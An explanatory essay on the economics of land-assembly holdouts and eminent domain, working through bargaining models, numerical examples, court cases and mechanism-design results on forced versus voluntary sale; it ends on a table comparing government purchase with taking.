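# Holdouts and compulsory land assembly: judging the economic case for forced sale

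## What a holdout is and how it is used to justify forced sale

A holdout is an owner who refuses to sell a plot that a buyer needs for a larger project. The term is used mostly in disputes over land assembly, the joining of separately owned plots into one site. A railway, for instance, needs an unbroken strip of land, so one farmer in the middle of the route can stop it. In most countries the state can force the sale and pay a price that a court or an official sets. Economists usually defend this power as a way to overcome holdouts. Whether that defence works depends on a few quantities, which an example with two plots can show.

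### Two owners and a buyer

Suppose two people own adjoining plots, and each values her own at $100,000. A developer would pay up to $250,000 for both plots and nothing for one alone. The joined site is therefore worth $50,000 more to the developer than the separate plots are to their owners, and this difference is the assembly surplus. All three are better off if each owner receives more than $100,000 and the developer pays less than $250,000 in total.

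The $100,000 is each owner's reservation price, the lowest price at which she would rather sell than keep the land. Market value is what the plot would fetch in an ordinary sale, say $90,000. A gap like this is normal. *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation* (Miceli and Segerson, 2007) explains it with a supply curve, on which the owners who have not sold at the going price are those with reservation prices above it.

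Each owner also has a veto, since one plot is useless to the developer without the other. Suppose the first neighbour sells for $100,000. The developer can now resell that plot for $90,000 or combine it with the second into a site worth $250,000. He would therefore pay up to $160,000 for the second plot, even though at that price he loses $10,000 overall. If he expects this, he may never buy the first plot. Or both owners may wait, each hoping to sell last, a situation economists try to capture in bargaining models.

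A high price by itself hurts only the person who pays it. If the second owner gets $145,000, she takes most of the surplus, but the developer still builds. Something is wasted only when the deal collapses, drags on, or never starts. Miceli and Segerson note that some writers describe the holdout as a monopolist whose prices lead to too few projects, while others describe a breakdown in bargaining whose main harm is delay.

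An owner is a strategic holdout if she refuses an offer above her reservation price in the hope of a larger share, as when she turns down $120,000 for a plot she would sell for $100,000. If instead she grew up in the house and would not leave it for less than $160,000, turning down $120,000 is a sincere refusal. There is then no surplus, because the two plots are worth $260,000 to their owners and only $250,000 to the developer. Forcing this sale would be over-assembly, the joining of plots that were worth more apart. The developer cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is strategic or sincere.

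### The power to force a sale

Eminent domain, called compulsory purchase in Britain, is the state's power to take property without the owner's consent in return for compensation. Legislatures have often delegated this power to private companies, especially railways. The power is much older than the economic argument for it. The economist Bruce Benson traces it to the Norman conquest, after which English kings granted land to subordinates but kept a right to take it back, and the barons tried to limit the king's arbitrary takings. Given this history, we should not expect the law to fit the holdout argument closely, though the history does not refute the argument.

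In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property only for "public use" and with "just compensation". Lawyers disagree about what counts as public use. On the narrow view, the public must own the facility, or the private owner must have a legal duty to serve everyone, as a utility does. On the broad view, almost any public benefit qualifies. The Supreme Court took the broad view by five votes to four in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), when it let a Connecticut city take homes for private redevelopment. By 2025, forty-five states had passed reforms in response, and four sitting justices had shown interest in revisiting or overruling the decision, according to Claeys, Schleicher and Somin's *Introduction to the Yale Journal on Regulation Symposium on the Twentieth Anniversary*.

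American courts generally set compensation at fair market value, so each neighbour in the example would receive $90,000 for a plot she values at $100,000. The judge Richard Posner, replying to the economist Gary Becker in *On Eminent Domain* (2005), called this shortfall a tax. If a property's market value is X and its full value to the owner is 1.2X, the government pays X and the owner loses the other 0.2X. Land then looks cheaper to the government than it is. A developer with the same power would pay $180,000 for a joined site worth only $190,000 to him, gaining $10,000 while the owners lost $20,000.

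Compensation is not based on the owner's reservation price because only the owner knows it, and she has every reason to exaggerate it. Miceli and Segerson report that many Canadian jurisdictions once paid "value to the owner" but gave it up for this reason.

### Property rules and liability rules

Legal scholars usually discuss the choice between bargaining and force in terms taken from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed 1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone can take the thing by paying a price set by an outside body, even if the holder would have asked for more. The same house can fall under both rules, because a neighbour who wants it has to bargain with the owner, while a highway department with the power of eminent domain can take it at the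 set price.

Calabresi and Melamed use an imaginary tract called Guidacres to explain why a society might want the liability rule. A thousand people each own one of its thousand identical parcels and value it at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town want to turn the tract into a park, which is worth an average of $100 to each of them. The park would cost $8 million in lost uses and yield $10 million in benefits. But the owners can guess that the park is worth $2 million more to the town than the land is to them. If enough of them demand more than $10,000 per parcel, the total passes $10 million and the town gets no park. Having an official set the price removes this obstacle.

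Bargaining can also succeed but waste money. Suppose that $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties would persuade the owners to reveal their true valuations, and that $1 million would exclude townspeople who refuse to pay. The park would then cost $9.5 million in total, and the town would buy it. But if officials could have valued the parcels and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, the market was an expensive way to find out what the land was worth. High bargaining costs are therefore said to favour liability rules. Calabresi and Melamed think the expense or absence of a market valuation may be the most common reason for having such rules.

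They acknowledge the weak point, which is that an official cannot tell whether an owner is bluffing. In their example, an owner named Taney says his land is worth $12,000 to him, though several neighbours have sold identical tracts for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place, in which case the official price could be far below anything he would accept. The Guidacres example gives a clear answer because it stipulates that every owner values his land at $8,000, which no real official would know. If the average had been $10,500, the park would have been a mistake, and the failed negotiations would have looked the same.

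### Holdouts and free riders

Even if all the owners agreed to accept $8 million, Guidacres might still fail to raise the money, because a citizen who values the park at $100 can say it is worth $50 to her, or nothing, and count on others to pay. She is a free rider, someone who expects to enjoy the park without contributing. The free-rider problem affects public goods, which are goods whose benefits a provider cannot withhold from people who have not paid.

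People often run the two problems together, since both can stop a worthwhile project and both look like reasons for the state to step in. Miceli (2009), in *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use*, pulls them apart. His free-rider model has two consumers, each deciding whether to buy one unit of some good at cost c. A unit gives its buyer a benefit v and gives the other person a spillover α, and the numbers satisfy

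v + α > c > v.

Suppose two neighbours can each buy a unit of a good for $100, and each unit is worth $70 to its buyer and $60 to the other neighbour. A neighbour who buys alone loses $30. If the other has already bought, she gains $60 by not buying but only $30 by buying. So neither buys, although each would be $30 better off if both did. The government can solve this problem by taxing each of them $100 and buying two units, which Miceli calls a forced purchase.

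With a holdout the spillover runs between sellers. Whoever sells first makes the remaining plot more valuable to the buyer, and gets nothing for having done so, which is a reason not to go first. Taxing people does not help, because the buyer may have plenty of money. What is missing is a willing seller, and Miceli's remedy is a forced sale. The two remedies can apply together, separately or not at all:

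| | Plots with one owner, or no special site | Many plots with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Users pay for what they get** | Ordinary purchase: neither tax nor force | Private development: forced sale only |
| **Users can free-ride** | Police station on a single plot: tax only | Highway: tax and forced sale |

Policing, for example, is a public good that taxpayers should fund, but that does not by itself justify seizing land for a police station, just as it does not justify conscripting officers or commandeering patrol cars. A town can buy the land and cars and hire the officers, as a private security firm would.

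Miceli disagrees with the courts about what justifies taking land for private development. In *Kelo*, the majority relied on the jobs and tax revenue that the scheme was supposed to bring. Miceli objects that nearly every business brings some benefit of that kind, and that such benefits would be a reason to subsidize a business, not to take land for it. He still thinks the Court reached the right result, because he believes the city faced a holdout problem. Posner could not tell from the opinions whether it did, and the Court had not discussed the question.

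Some hard bargains also involve no holdout. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.*, a 1962 Oklahoma case, a company had promised to restore a couple's land after strip-mining it, then refused because the work would cost $29,000 and add only $300 to the land's market value. The court required the company to pay only $300. Miceli thinks the court was wrong. The couple and the company were in a bilateral monopoly, since neither had anyone else to deal with, but there was only one owner and no land to assemble, so he would have left them to negotiate.

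### The argument in premises

One popular defence of eminent domain does not get as far as any of this. It is that the state must be able to act when an owner turns down a "reasonable" price. Miceli and Segerson (1998), in *Takings*, reject it, since the point of protecting an owner with a property rule is that she may decline a sale that would leave her worse off. Something more than stubbornness has to justify force. Spelled out, the holdout argument runs like this:

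1. The joined site would be worth more than the separate plots are worth to their present owners.
2. Owners can gain by refusing offers above their reservation prices, and their refusals will prevent or delay the sale.
3. Voluntary means, such as buying in secret or choosing another site, will not overcome the refusals at an acceptable cost.
4. Compulsion costs less than it saves.

Therefore the state should be able to force the sale.

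A judge, legislator or planner who hears a holdout claim has to test each premise, because the conclusion depends on all of them. They can easily accept too quickly that a surplus exists. Becker points out that the best evidence of a surplus is a buyer who can fully compensate the old owners and still gain, and a buyer who can force the sale doesn't have to pass that test. The claim about refusals is less settled than its popularity suggests. Miceli and Segerson (2006), in *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*, remark that people commonly cite the holdout problem to justify eminent domain without understanding it well.

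The costs of compulsion include low payments to sincere owners and influence costs, the money and effort that people spend on swaying a court or authority over a taking or its price. Calabresi and Melamed consider the objection that these costs have no upper limit, whereas the loss from a failed market can never exceed what it would have cost to make the market work. They answer that the harm sometimes has a known limit. If an owner recently offered to sell for $500,000 more than the buyer is now offering, a forced sale at a price in between cannot cost her more than $500,000. They concede that she may also resent the coercion, but townspeople may also resent going without a park. This answer works only for owners who have named a price, not for those who never put their land up for sale.

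A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found Miceli convincing on holdouts but thought he sometimes overestimated how well judges can assess complex economic questions.

Posner argues that holdout power is the only justification for eminent domain, and that it is as good a justification for a private pipeline company as for a government. Miceli agrees, and wants courts to look for a holdout problem instead of a public benefit. The property scholar Thomas Merrill, whose analysis Miceli and Segerson build on, also accepts the reasoning, but expects the expense of condemnation to keep governments from using it where an ordinary purchase would do. Miceli and Segerson explain that Richard Epstein, a law professor and classical liberal, considers a holdout necessary but not sufficient to justify forced sale, because the party with the power to take must not also keep the whole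 surplus.

Benson rejects the case for compulsion in road building, arguing that private road companies would meet fewer holdouts than people suppose and that government failure is the more serious problem. The libertarian economist Walter Block goes further in *Walter Block & Richard Epstein Debate on Eminent Domain*, allowing a forced sale only where the owner agreed to the possibility beforehand, as the members of a condominium might. Without that agreement, he would oppose the sale even if all four premises were true.

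## Working out whether owners gain by holding out

The second premise of the holdout argument, that owners can gain by turning down good offers, is not obvious. An owner who refuses $20,000 more than her reservation price may lose that gain for good, so she needs a reason to take the risk. Economists have offered two. In the overpricing account, each owner asks too much because she ignores the sales that other owners lose because of her price, and some good projects never happen. In the delay account, everyone expects a deal eventually, but each owner wants to sell last, so the project happens late. Amounts in the worked examples below are in thousands of dollars.

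### Owners who ask too much

Babaioff, Blumrosen and Nisan (2017), in *Selling Complementary Goods*, trace the overpricing account to an 1838 book by Augustin Cournot. His example was brass, which is made of zinc and copper. A brass maker needs both metals, so he cares only about their combined price. Cournot showed that two firms selling the metals separately charge more in total than one firm selling both, which leaves both the buyers and the sellers worse off. Goods like these are called perfect complements. Two stretches of a canal with different owners are another example, since every boat has to pay both tolls. Legal scholars call the result the tragedy of the anticommons.

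Suppose a developer needs every plot on a site. The owners know only that the site's value to him is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. For simplicity, they value their own plots at zero, so any sale is worthwhile. Each owner names a price, and the developer buys if the total is no more than the site is worth to him.

A single owner who asks P makes a sale with probability (300 − P)/300. Her expected income is P(300 − P)/300, which is highest when P is 150. At that price, she sells half the time and has an expected income of 75.

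If the site has two owners and each asks 75, the total is still 150 and each expects 37.5. But one of them can do better by asking for 1 more. The developer buys half the time, so the extra 1 is worth 0.50 to her. It also lowers the chance of a sale by 1/300, which costs her 1/300 of 75, or 0.25. Her neighbour loses 0.25 too, but she has no reason to count that loss. A sole owner would bear both losses, which cancel the 0.50 gain, and so would stay at 150.

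The neighbour reasons the same way. If the other owners together ask for Q, the remaining owner does best by asking (300 − Q)/2. When all n owners follow this rule, each asks 300/(n+1), and the chance of a sale is 1/(n+1).

| Owners | Each asks | Total price | Chance of a sale | Owners' expected income, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 1/2 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1/3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 27.3 | 272.7 | 1/11 | 24.8 |

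Each of the ten owners asks for less than a tenth of what the site might be worth, so none looks greedy. But if they all lowered their price to 15, they would triple their expected income. As the number of owners grows, the chance of a sale falls towards zero. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, draw on Cournot's theory to conclude that fully respecting sellers' property rights eliminates all trade as the number of sellers grows.

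The sellers can also get stuck charging too much when a lower price would earn them both more. Babaioff and colleagues describe a market in which a few buyers would pay a lot for a pair of goods and most would pay little. Suppose there are ten buyers, one who would pay 2 for the pair and nine who would pay 1. If each seller charges 0.5, they sell ten pairs and earn 5 each. If each charges 1, they sell one pair and earn 1 each, but neither gains by cutting her price alone, because she would have to give her good away to reach the other nine buyers. Sellers who start at a price of zero and adjust in turn end up charging 1 each.

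Divided ownership accounts for only some of the lost sales in the table. A sole owner also fails to sell half the time, because she has to guess how much the site is worth to the developer. Adding a second owner lowers the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 1/3. The pattern is similar if the owners themselves value the land. If two owners value their plots at 100 each, a sale is worthwhile only when the site is worth more than 200 to the developer, which happens a third of the time. A sole owner of both plots would sell in a sixth of all cases, and two separate owners in a ninth.

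The overpricing account assumes that the owners do not know the developer's value and that nobody renegotiates when the prices turn out to be too high. If two owners knew the value was 200, they could ask for 100 each and he would buy. Now suppose ten owners who do not know the value ask for 272.7 in total, and the site is worth 250 to the developer. He does not buy, although all eleven people would gain from a lower price. In practice they would probably negotiate again. The account fits best where owners post prices and stick to them, as the owners of a canal might with their tolls, and less well where people haggle over a house.

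### Owners who wait to sell last

The delay account starts from haggling. In the bargaining model of Miceli and Segerson, a developer needs two identical plots and can buy each of them early or late. Everybody knows all the relevant figures:

- V = 300, the value of the finished project
- v = 100, each owner's reservation price
- m = 80, the market value of a plot, which is also what one plot alone is worth to the developer
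- d = 10, the cost of finishing late

If the developer still lacks a plot at the end of the late period, he gives up. The prices follow the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that gives each person in the negotiation what she would have had without a deal, plus an equal share of whatever the deal adds.

We can find the prices by working backwards. Suppose first that both owners wait. The project is now worth 290, and the owners would keep land worth 200 to them if the talks failed, so a deal adds 90. The three parties get 30 each, and each owner sells for

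(V − d + v)/3 = 130.

Suppose instead that one owner sold early and the other waited. The developer already has a plot worth 80 to him on its own. What he paid for it is gone whether or not he buys the other one, so it does not affect the bargain. The second plot would turn his 80 into 290, a gain of 210, and its owner values it at 100. That leaves 110 to split between two people, and the late seller gets

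(V − d + v − m)/2 = 155.

The early seller in this case does badly. The developer expects to pay 155 for the other plot, so only 135 of the 290 is left for the two of them. She needs at least 100. They split the remaining 35, and her price is

(V − d + v + m)/4 = 117.5.

Finally, both owners may come to the table early. If those talks failed, they could all bargain late, when each owner would get 130 and the developer 30. Selling now saves the 10 that delay would cost, and they share it equally, so each owner gets

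(V + v)/3 = 133.3.

| | Early seller gets | Late seller gets | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both sell early** | 133.3 each | | 33.3 |
| **One early, one late** | 117.5 | 155 | 17.5 |
| **Both sell late** | | 130 each | 30 |

The owners, Ann and Bob, each choose whether to sell early or wait, and Ann chooses first. If she sells early, Bob gets 133.3 by selling early too, or 155 by waiting. If she waits, he gets 117.5 by selling early, or 130 by waiting. Bob therefore waits whatever she does. Ann can work this out, so she expects 117.5 if she sells early and 130 if she waits, and she waits too. Because both sell late, the project loses 10 in value, and Ann, Bob and the buyer each end up 3.3 worse off than if both owners had sold early.

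Each owner gains by holding out, given what the other does, but together they lose. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all chosen differently. Neither owner will sell first, because the other could then collect 155 at her expense. As a result, the owner people usually have in mind when they talk about holdouts, who profits at her neighbour's expense, never appears in this example.

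In the model, the lone early seller gets 117.5, though she could get 130 by withdrawing from bargaining and selling late with her neighbour. This is a little odd, since we would expect her to withdraw. Miceli and Segerson note that letting her withdraw has the same result as if she had never come to bargain, so both owners still wait.

### What makes waiting pay

Bob compares 155 with 133.3, and rearranging the two formulas shows what his choice depends on. He waits if

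d < (V − 2v)/3 + (v − m).

The first term on the right is a third of the assembly surplus, and the second is the gap between what a plot is worth to its owner and what it is worth to the developer on its own. Here they are 33.3 and 20, so Bob waits as long as delay costs less than 53.3. The gap matters because a developer who has bought one plot is in a weak position. He has paid 117.5 for something worth 80 to him, and he loses money unless he buys the other plot.

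Holding out becomes less likely as delay becomes more expensive, because late sellers get a share of whatever value is left. If delay costs 50, both owners wait and the 50 is lost. If delay costs 60, a lone late seller would get only 130, less than the 133.3 from selling early. Bob would then sell early if Ann did, so Ann sells early, Bob follows, and nothing is lost. Miceli and Segerson's abstract describes holdouts as inevitable without eminent domain, but that is too strong, because a high enough cost of delay prevents them in their own model. A developer who tells a court that any delay would ruin the project is also giving the court a reason to expect the owners to settle, provided they know about the danger and would share in the loss.

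A single seller never gains by waiting in this model. Suppose Ann owned both plots and valued them at 200. She and the developer would split the surplus evenly, giving her 250 if she sold early and 245 if she sold late. Delay only shrinks the surplus, because there is no neighbour whose sale could weaken the developer's position while she waits. Miceli and Segerson conclude that a true holdout problem can arise only in land assembly. This result depends on everyone knowing everyone's values. An owner whose reservation price is private might refuse an early offer to make the developer think that price is high.

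A single seller can exploit a buyer in a different way, which economists call a holdup, if the buyer has already spent money he cannot get back. *Holdups and Holdouts* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) gives the example of *Goebel v. Linn*, an 1882 case about a brewer who had a contract for ice. The market price of ice rose after an unusually warm winter, and the ice company refused to deliver at the agreed price. The brewer paid more because his beer would otherwise have spoiled. A buyer can often avoid a holdup by settling the price before he invests, or by merging with the supplier.

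The two problems can occur together. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), several residents sued over noise and dust from a cement plant. The court let the plant, which represented more than $45 million in assets, keep running and pay damages estimated at $185,000. If the court had ordered it to close, the company would have had to buy the residents' permission after building the plant, which is a holdup. Any one resident could also have refused and kept the plant shut, which is a holdout. Only the holdout problem depends on how many people the buyer must bargain with. A judge who hears that a project has already cost a lot should therefore ask whether the buyer could have bargained first.

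### How the power to take changes the price

Now suppose the developer can take any plot he has not bought by the late period. He pays the owner the market value of 80 and also bears a litigation cost t of 5 per plot. If both owners wait, he takes both plots and keeps 290 − 170 = 120, so the owners should believe his threat to take them.

Bargaining early now looks very different. An owner who refuses to sell can expect 80, not 130. An early deal saves the delay cost of 10 and the litigation costs of 10, and the three parties share this 20 equally. Each owner gets

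m + (d + 2t)/3 = 86.7.

If only one owner negotiated early, she would get m + t/2 = 82.5, because buying her plot would save the developer one lawsuit. An owner who waits gets 80. Selling early is therefore better whatever the neighbour does, so both owners sell immediately. The threat prevents delay without the developer having to carry it out.

But 86.7 is less than the 100 at which each owner values her plot. The power to take reduces what the two owners receive between them from 260 to 173.3, and raises what the developer keeps from 30 to 126.7. The three of them are 10 better off in total, but 86.7 has moved from the owners to the developer. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much one cares about who gets the money. An economist who counts only the total would approve, even though the owners are worse off than if the developer had never turned up.

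Compulsion can even reduce total value. Suppose a project is worth 190 and the owners value the land it needs at 200. Without compulsion nobody would build it, since the developer could not pay both owners enough. With compulsion he could take both plots late and still keep 10, so the threat is credible and the owners sell for 86.7 each. He makes 16.7, they lose 26.7 between them, and the project destroys 10 of value. This over-assembly happens through sales that look voluntary, so a count of condemnation suits would miss it.

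Miceli and Segerson say the wasteful projects are those worth more than the two prices together but less than the owners' combined valuation, which in this example means between 173.3 and 200. In fact, the power to take produces only wasteful projects worth between 180 and 200. Below 180, taking both plots late would cost the developer more than the project is worth, so the owners can ignore the threat.

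The owners' only protection is the expense of taking their land. Their price falls below their own valuation whenever v − m is greater than (d + 2t)/3, so a quick and cheap procedure leaves them worse off. If litigation cost 25 per plot instead of 5, they would sell for exactly 100. Owners who are more attached to their homes may fight harder in court, which would raise t. This is part of the reasoning behind Merrill's view that eminent domain tends to limit itself. But the protection is fragile because it depends on owners being able to afford litigation.

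The low price comes from the level of compensation, not from the threat itself. If compensation were 100 per plot, both owners would still sell early, for 106.7, and no project worth less than 200 would go ahead.

### When the developer never starts

In the two-period game, the developer always gets both plots, so holding out can waste no more than the cost of delay. *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) shows how the project itself can be lost. In this model there is no delay. The developer bargains with the owners in a fixed order, and each sale is final.

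With the same values as before, the second owner gets 160 and the first gets 120. The developer pays 280 for a site worth 300, so he goes ahead. If the site were worth 210, still 10 more than the land is worth to its owners, the second owner would get 115. That would leave 95 for the first owner, who won't sell for less than 100. The developer foresees this and makes no offer. With two plots, he starts only if the project is worth at least 2v + (v − m), or 220.

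The requirement grows quickly with the number of plots. For n plots, the project must be worth at least

nv + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(v − m).

In the model, a three-plot project has to be worth 380, although the owners value the land at 300. With five plots the figures are 1,020 and 500, and with ten they are 21,260 and 1,000. It seems unlikely that a ten-plot project really has to be worth more than twenty times the land. Developers do sometimes assemble sites of that size, so they probably do not bargain in the way the model assumes.

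These numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that one plot alone is worth less to the developer than to its owner. If m equalled v, the second term would vanish and every worthwhile project would go ahead, although later sellers would still get higher prices. The second assumption is that sales are final. If the developer could cancel his earlier purchases when a later owner asked too much, he would not be stuck with plots he had overpaid for. Everyone would then get an equal share of the surplus, and he would start every worthwhile project. A legislator who is told that assembly is impossible should therefore ask whether the buyer had to commit to the first owners.

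### The number of owners and the size of their plots

The economists Flavio Menezes and Rohan Pitchford, who studied the delay problem in several papers, also let owners choose when to negotiate. In *A model of seller holdout* (2004), they find that owners hold out only if the buyer's objects are complements, that is, worth more to the buyer together than apart. Stronger complementarity makes holding out more likely and increases the resulting loss. Miceli and Segerson's condition for waiting similarly implies that owners will accept a higher delay cost when the project is more valuable, because they have more to bargain over. If the finished project were worth 600 instead of 300, Bob would accept a delay cost of up to 153.3.

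Competition between the sellers causes the delay. Owners who negotiate at the same time have to share the surplus with each other, as Ann and Bob do when they get a third each, so each would rather negotiate alone. *The land assembly problem revisited* (Menezes and Pitchford 2001) shows that this kind of competition can cause delay and that cooperation between the owners removes it. *Endogenous transactions costs in multi-seller model* (Menezes and Pitchford 2001) extends the argument to any number of owners and shows that, if the competition is strong enough, the probability of delay rises with the number of owners. Miceli and Segerson report a similar result by the economist Hongbin Cai, who used a different bargaining procedure and found that the delay can be infinite.

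These results depend on different conditions. Menezes and Pitchford (2000), in *The Hold-Out Problem*, find that owners hold out when the developer values a single block exactly as its owner does, or when the whole site is valuable enough. In Miceli and Segerson's sequential model, equal valuations eliminate the holdout problem. The results differ because Menezes and Pitchford's owners can stay out of negotiations, while owners in the sequential model can't choose when they bargain. Equal valuations keep the first purchase from locking the developer in, but an owner can still want to sell last.

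Plot size also matters. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts (2021), in *Hold out in land assembly for residential development*, explain that two earlier models, by Wolfgang Eckart (1985) and William Strange (1995), predict higher prices, relative to size, for smaller plots. If the owner of a tenth of the site raises her price by 20%, the total price rises by about 2%, so she can hope the developer will accept it. If the owner of half the site does the same, the total rises by about 10%. The large owner also has more to lose if the project fails, and may ask for less to prevent that. The pattern is extreme in Cournot's account. Both owners in the two-owner example would ask for 100 even if one of them had only a tenth of the land, so she would be asking nine times as much per square metre as her neighbour.

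Eckart and Strange also predict that a site split into more plots costs more in total. Each plot is a smaller part of the whole, so more owners feel free to ask for a high price, and there are fewer large owners to offset their demands. Developers can respond by building smaller projects or by building where fewer people own the land, often at the edge of the city. In *Land assembly*, Fu, McMillen and Somerville (2002) take from the same two models the prediction that the best size for a project falls as the number of plots rises. If so, some of the harm from holding out comes from developers redesigning or moving projects before any owner has refused an offer, and a court that looks only at failed negotiations will miss it. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts tested whether land prices bear out these predictions, using sales in Flanders.

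Eckart's and Strange's models differ from the delay models in what they assume people know. Eckart assumes imperfect information and studies how collusion among landowners affects prices. In Strange's model, the trouble arises mainly because the buyer does not know the owners' reservation prices. A developer who has to guess will sometimes offer an owner less than the owner's reservation price, and a sincere refusal can then stop the project.

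## Telling a strategic refusal from a sincere one

Forcing a strategic holdout to sell saves the project and transfers money, but forcing a sale on an owner who sincerely refuses may destroy value. A court cannot tell the two apart from the refusal alone. For example, the neighbour turned down $120,000 for one of the two plots that a developer wanted. A forced sale at that price saves the $50,000 surplus if she would have accepted $100,000, but costs her $40,000 if staying is worth $160,000 to her.

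Proving that she was sincere would not show whether the project is worthwhile. Suppose staying is worth $130,000 to her. The plots are worth $230,000 to their owners, $20,000 less than the joined site, so the sale should still happen, but at a higher price. With one reluctant owner, the developer can probably afford that price. With a hundred owners he may not be able to, because he does not know which of them need more.

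### Refusals without any strategy

Winn, McCarter and DeSantis (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, imagine a hotel that needs twenty parcels. Nineteen owners accept the developer's offer, and one, who grew up in his house, refuses. If each owner has a 95% chance of accepting, we should expect about one refusal. The chance that all twenty accept is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For fifty owners it is 8%.

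Kominers and Weyl, in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, apply the same 95% chance of acceptance to each of a hundred owners, which gives a 0.6% chance that all of them accept. To have an even chance of getting all hundred plots, the buyer would need to make offers that each owner had a 99.3% chance of accepting.

No owner in this calculation is bluffing, because each gets one final offer and gains nothing by refusing a price she likes. A legislator who hears that a hundred-plot project collapsed therefore cannot conclude that any owner was greedy.

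In practice, a buyer would go back to the few who refused and offer them more. This can win over sincere owners, but it also rewards strategic ones. Owners who expect a higher offer have a reason to refuse the first even when they like it. Making the first offer final removes these strategic refusals and leaves the sincere ones.

### Why better bargaining rules do not solve it

Perhaps a mediator could find rules under which people reveal what the land is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest case, with one seller and one buyer. Ideally, the rules would have three properties:

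- The sale happens whenever the buyer values the land more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Both people take part voluntarily, so neither expects to lose by joining in.
- No outsider has to contribute money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules can have all three if each person's value is private and the ranges of possible values overlap.

Suppose the land could be worth anything from nothing to $100,000 to the seller, and likewise to the buyer. A mediator asks each of them what it is worth to them. If a higher figure gets the seller a higher price, she will exaggerate, so her price must not depend on her own figure. The mediator can instead pay her the buyer's figure. She then wants to sell exactly when that figure is higher than the land's value to her, so she has no reason to lie. For the same reason, the mediator charges the buyer the seller's figure.

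If the land is worth $30,000 to the seller and $50,000 to the buyer, the seller receives $50,000, the buyer pays $30,000, and the mediator is $20,000 short, which is the whole gain from the sale. An entry fee cannot cover the shortfall, because a seller who values her land at nearly $100,000 will hardly ever sell it and so would refuse to pay the fee. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rules achieve every worthwhile sale with a smaller subsidy. If all values are equally likely, the subsidy has to average about $16,700 per negotiation.

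Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales must fail. Under the best rule in this example, the buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller, who values the plot at $30,000, does best by asking for $45,000, and the buyer, who values it at $50,000, offers $41,700, so a sale that would have gained them $20,000 fails. They trade only if the buyer values the land at least $25,000 more than the seller does. The rule loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gains, because the sales that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

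With only two people, then, the loss can be modest. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price loses at most half the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. If everyone knows that the buyer values the land more, the two can avoid any loss. For example, if the seller's value is never above $100,000 and the buyer's is never below it, they can always trade at $100,000.

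Large groups are much worse at reaching worthwhile agreements. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers decisions that need unanimous agreement, where each person's value is private and independent of the others'. In this setting, the chance that a group approves a worthwhile project goes to zero as the group grows. Kominers and Weyl explain that a buyer who can't use coercion has to pay every owner close to the highest value any owner could have.

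Suppose a hundred owners value their plots at between $50,000 and $150,000, with an average of $100,000, and the joined site is worth $12 million. The land is worth about $10 million to its owners, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But an owner who would sell for $60,000 can claim to need $150,000. If there were only one or two other owners, her claim might well stop the deal, which would discourage her from exaggerating. Among a hundred, it hardly affects whether the project goes ahead. To get her to state her true price, the buyer has to pay her nearly as much as the claim would have brought her. Paying every owner this way would cost almost $15 million for a site worth $12 million.

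The assumption of independent values matters. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) studies a polluting plant that needs the consent of everyone it affects. If people's costs are correlated, a mediator can check one person's claim against the others, and large groups can reach the efficient decision. This may not help much with land. Neighbours' values move together because they share a local market, but a court can already observe market prices. It can't observe how attached each owner is to her home, which may vary a lot from house to house. Pesendorfer's best scheme also pays people with high costs only if everyone reports high costs. A homeowner might therefore lose her house and get nothing because her neighbours were less attached to theirs.

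No rules can avoid the limits set by the theorems, so economists have looked for those that lose the least efficiency. *Second-best mechanisms for land assembly and hold-out problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2019) proposes an auction among buyers with a minimum price high enough to compensate the owners.

### Taking or buying when values are hidden

An official who takes the land does not know the owners' values either. In *Eminent Domain Versus Government Purchase of Land Given Imperfect Information*, a working paper later published in a journal as Shavell (2010), Shavell (2007) compares taking land with buying it when officials know the site's value to the public and how owners' values vary, but not any particular owner's value. They can take the land and pay the average value, or make all the owners the same final offer per acre and buy only if everyone accepts. Each dollar they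 spend has an extra social cost because taxes are expensive to collect and distort people's choices. Shavell calls refusals in this model "honest holdout" because nobody can gain by bluffing.

Suppose each plot is equally likely to be worth $50,000 or $150,000 to its owner. The site is worth $120,000 per plot to the public, and raising a dollar costs ten cents. If officials take a plot, they pay the owner $100,000, which costs $10,000 to raise. Subtracting that $10,000 from the plot's value to the public leaves $110,000.

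With a single owner, officials do better by offering $50,000. Half the time she accepts, and the public gets $120,000 less $5,000. Otherwise she keeps land worth $150,000 to her, so the average is $132,500. Shavell calls this the market test, in which an owner who values the land more than the public does keeps it.

The advantage shrinks as the number of plots grows, because one refusal ends the purchase:

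| Plots | Best offer per plot | Average value per plot if officials buy | Average value per plot if officials take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $132,500 | $110,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $116,250 | $110,000 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $108,125 | $110,000 |
| 10 | $150,000 | $105,000 | $110,000 |

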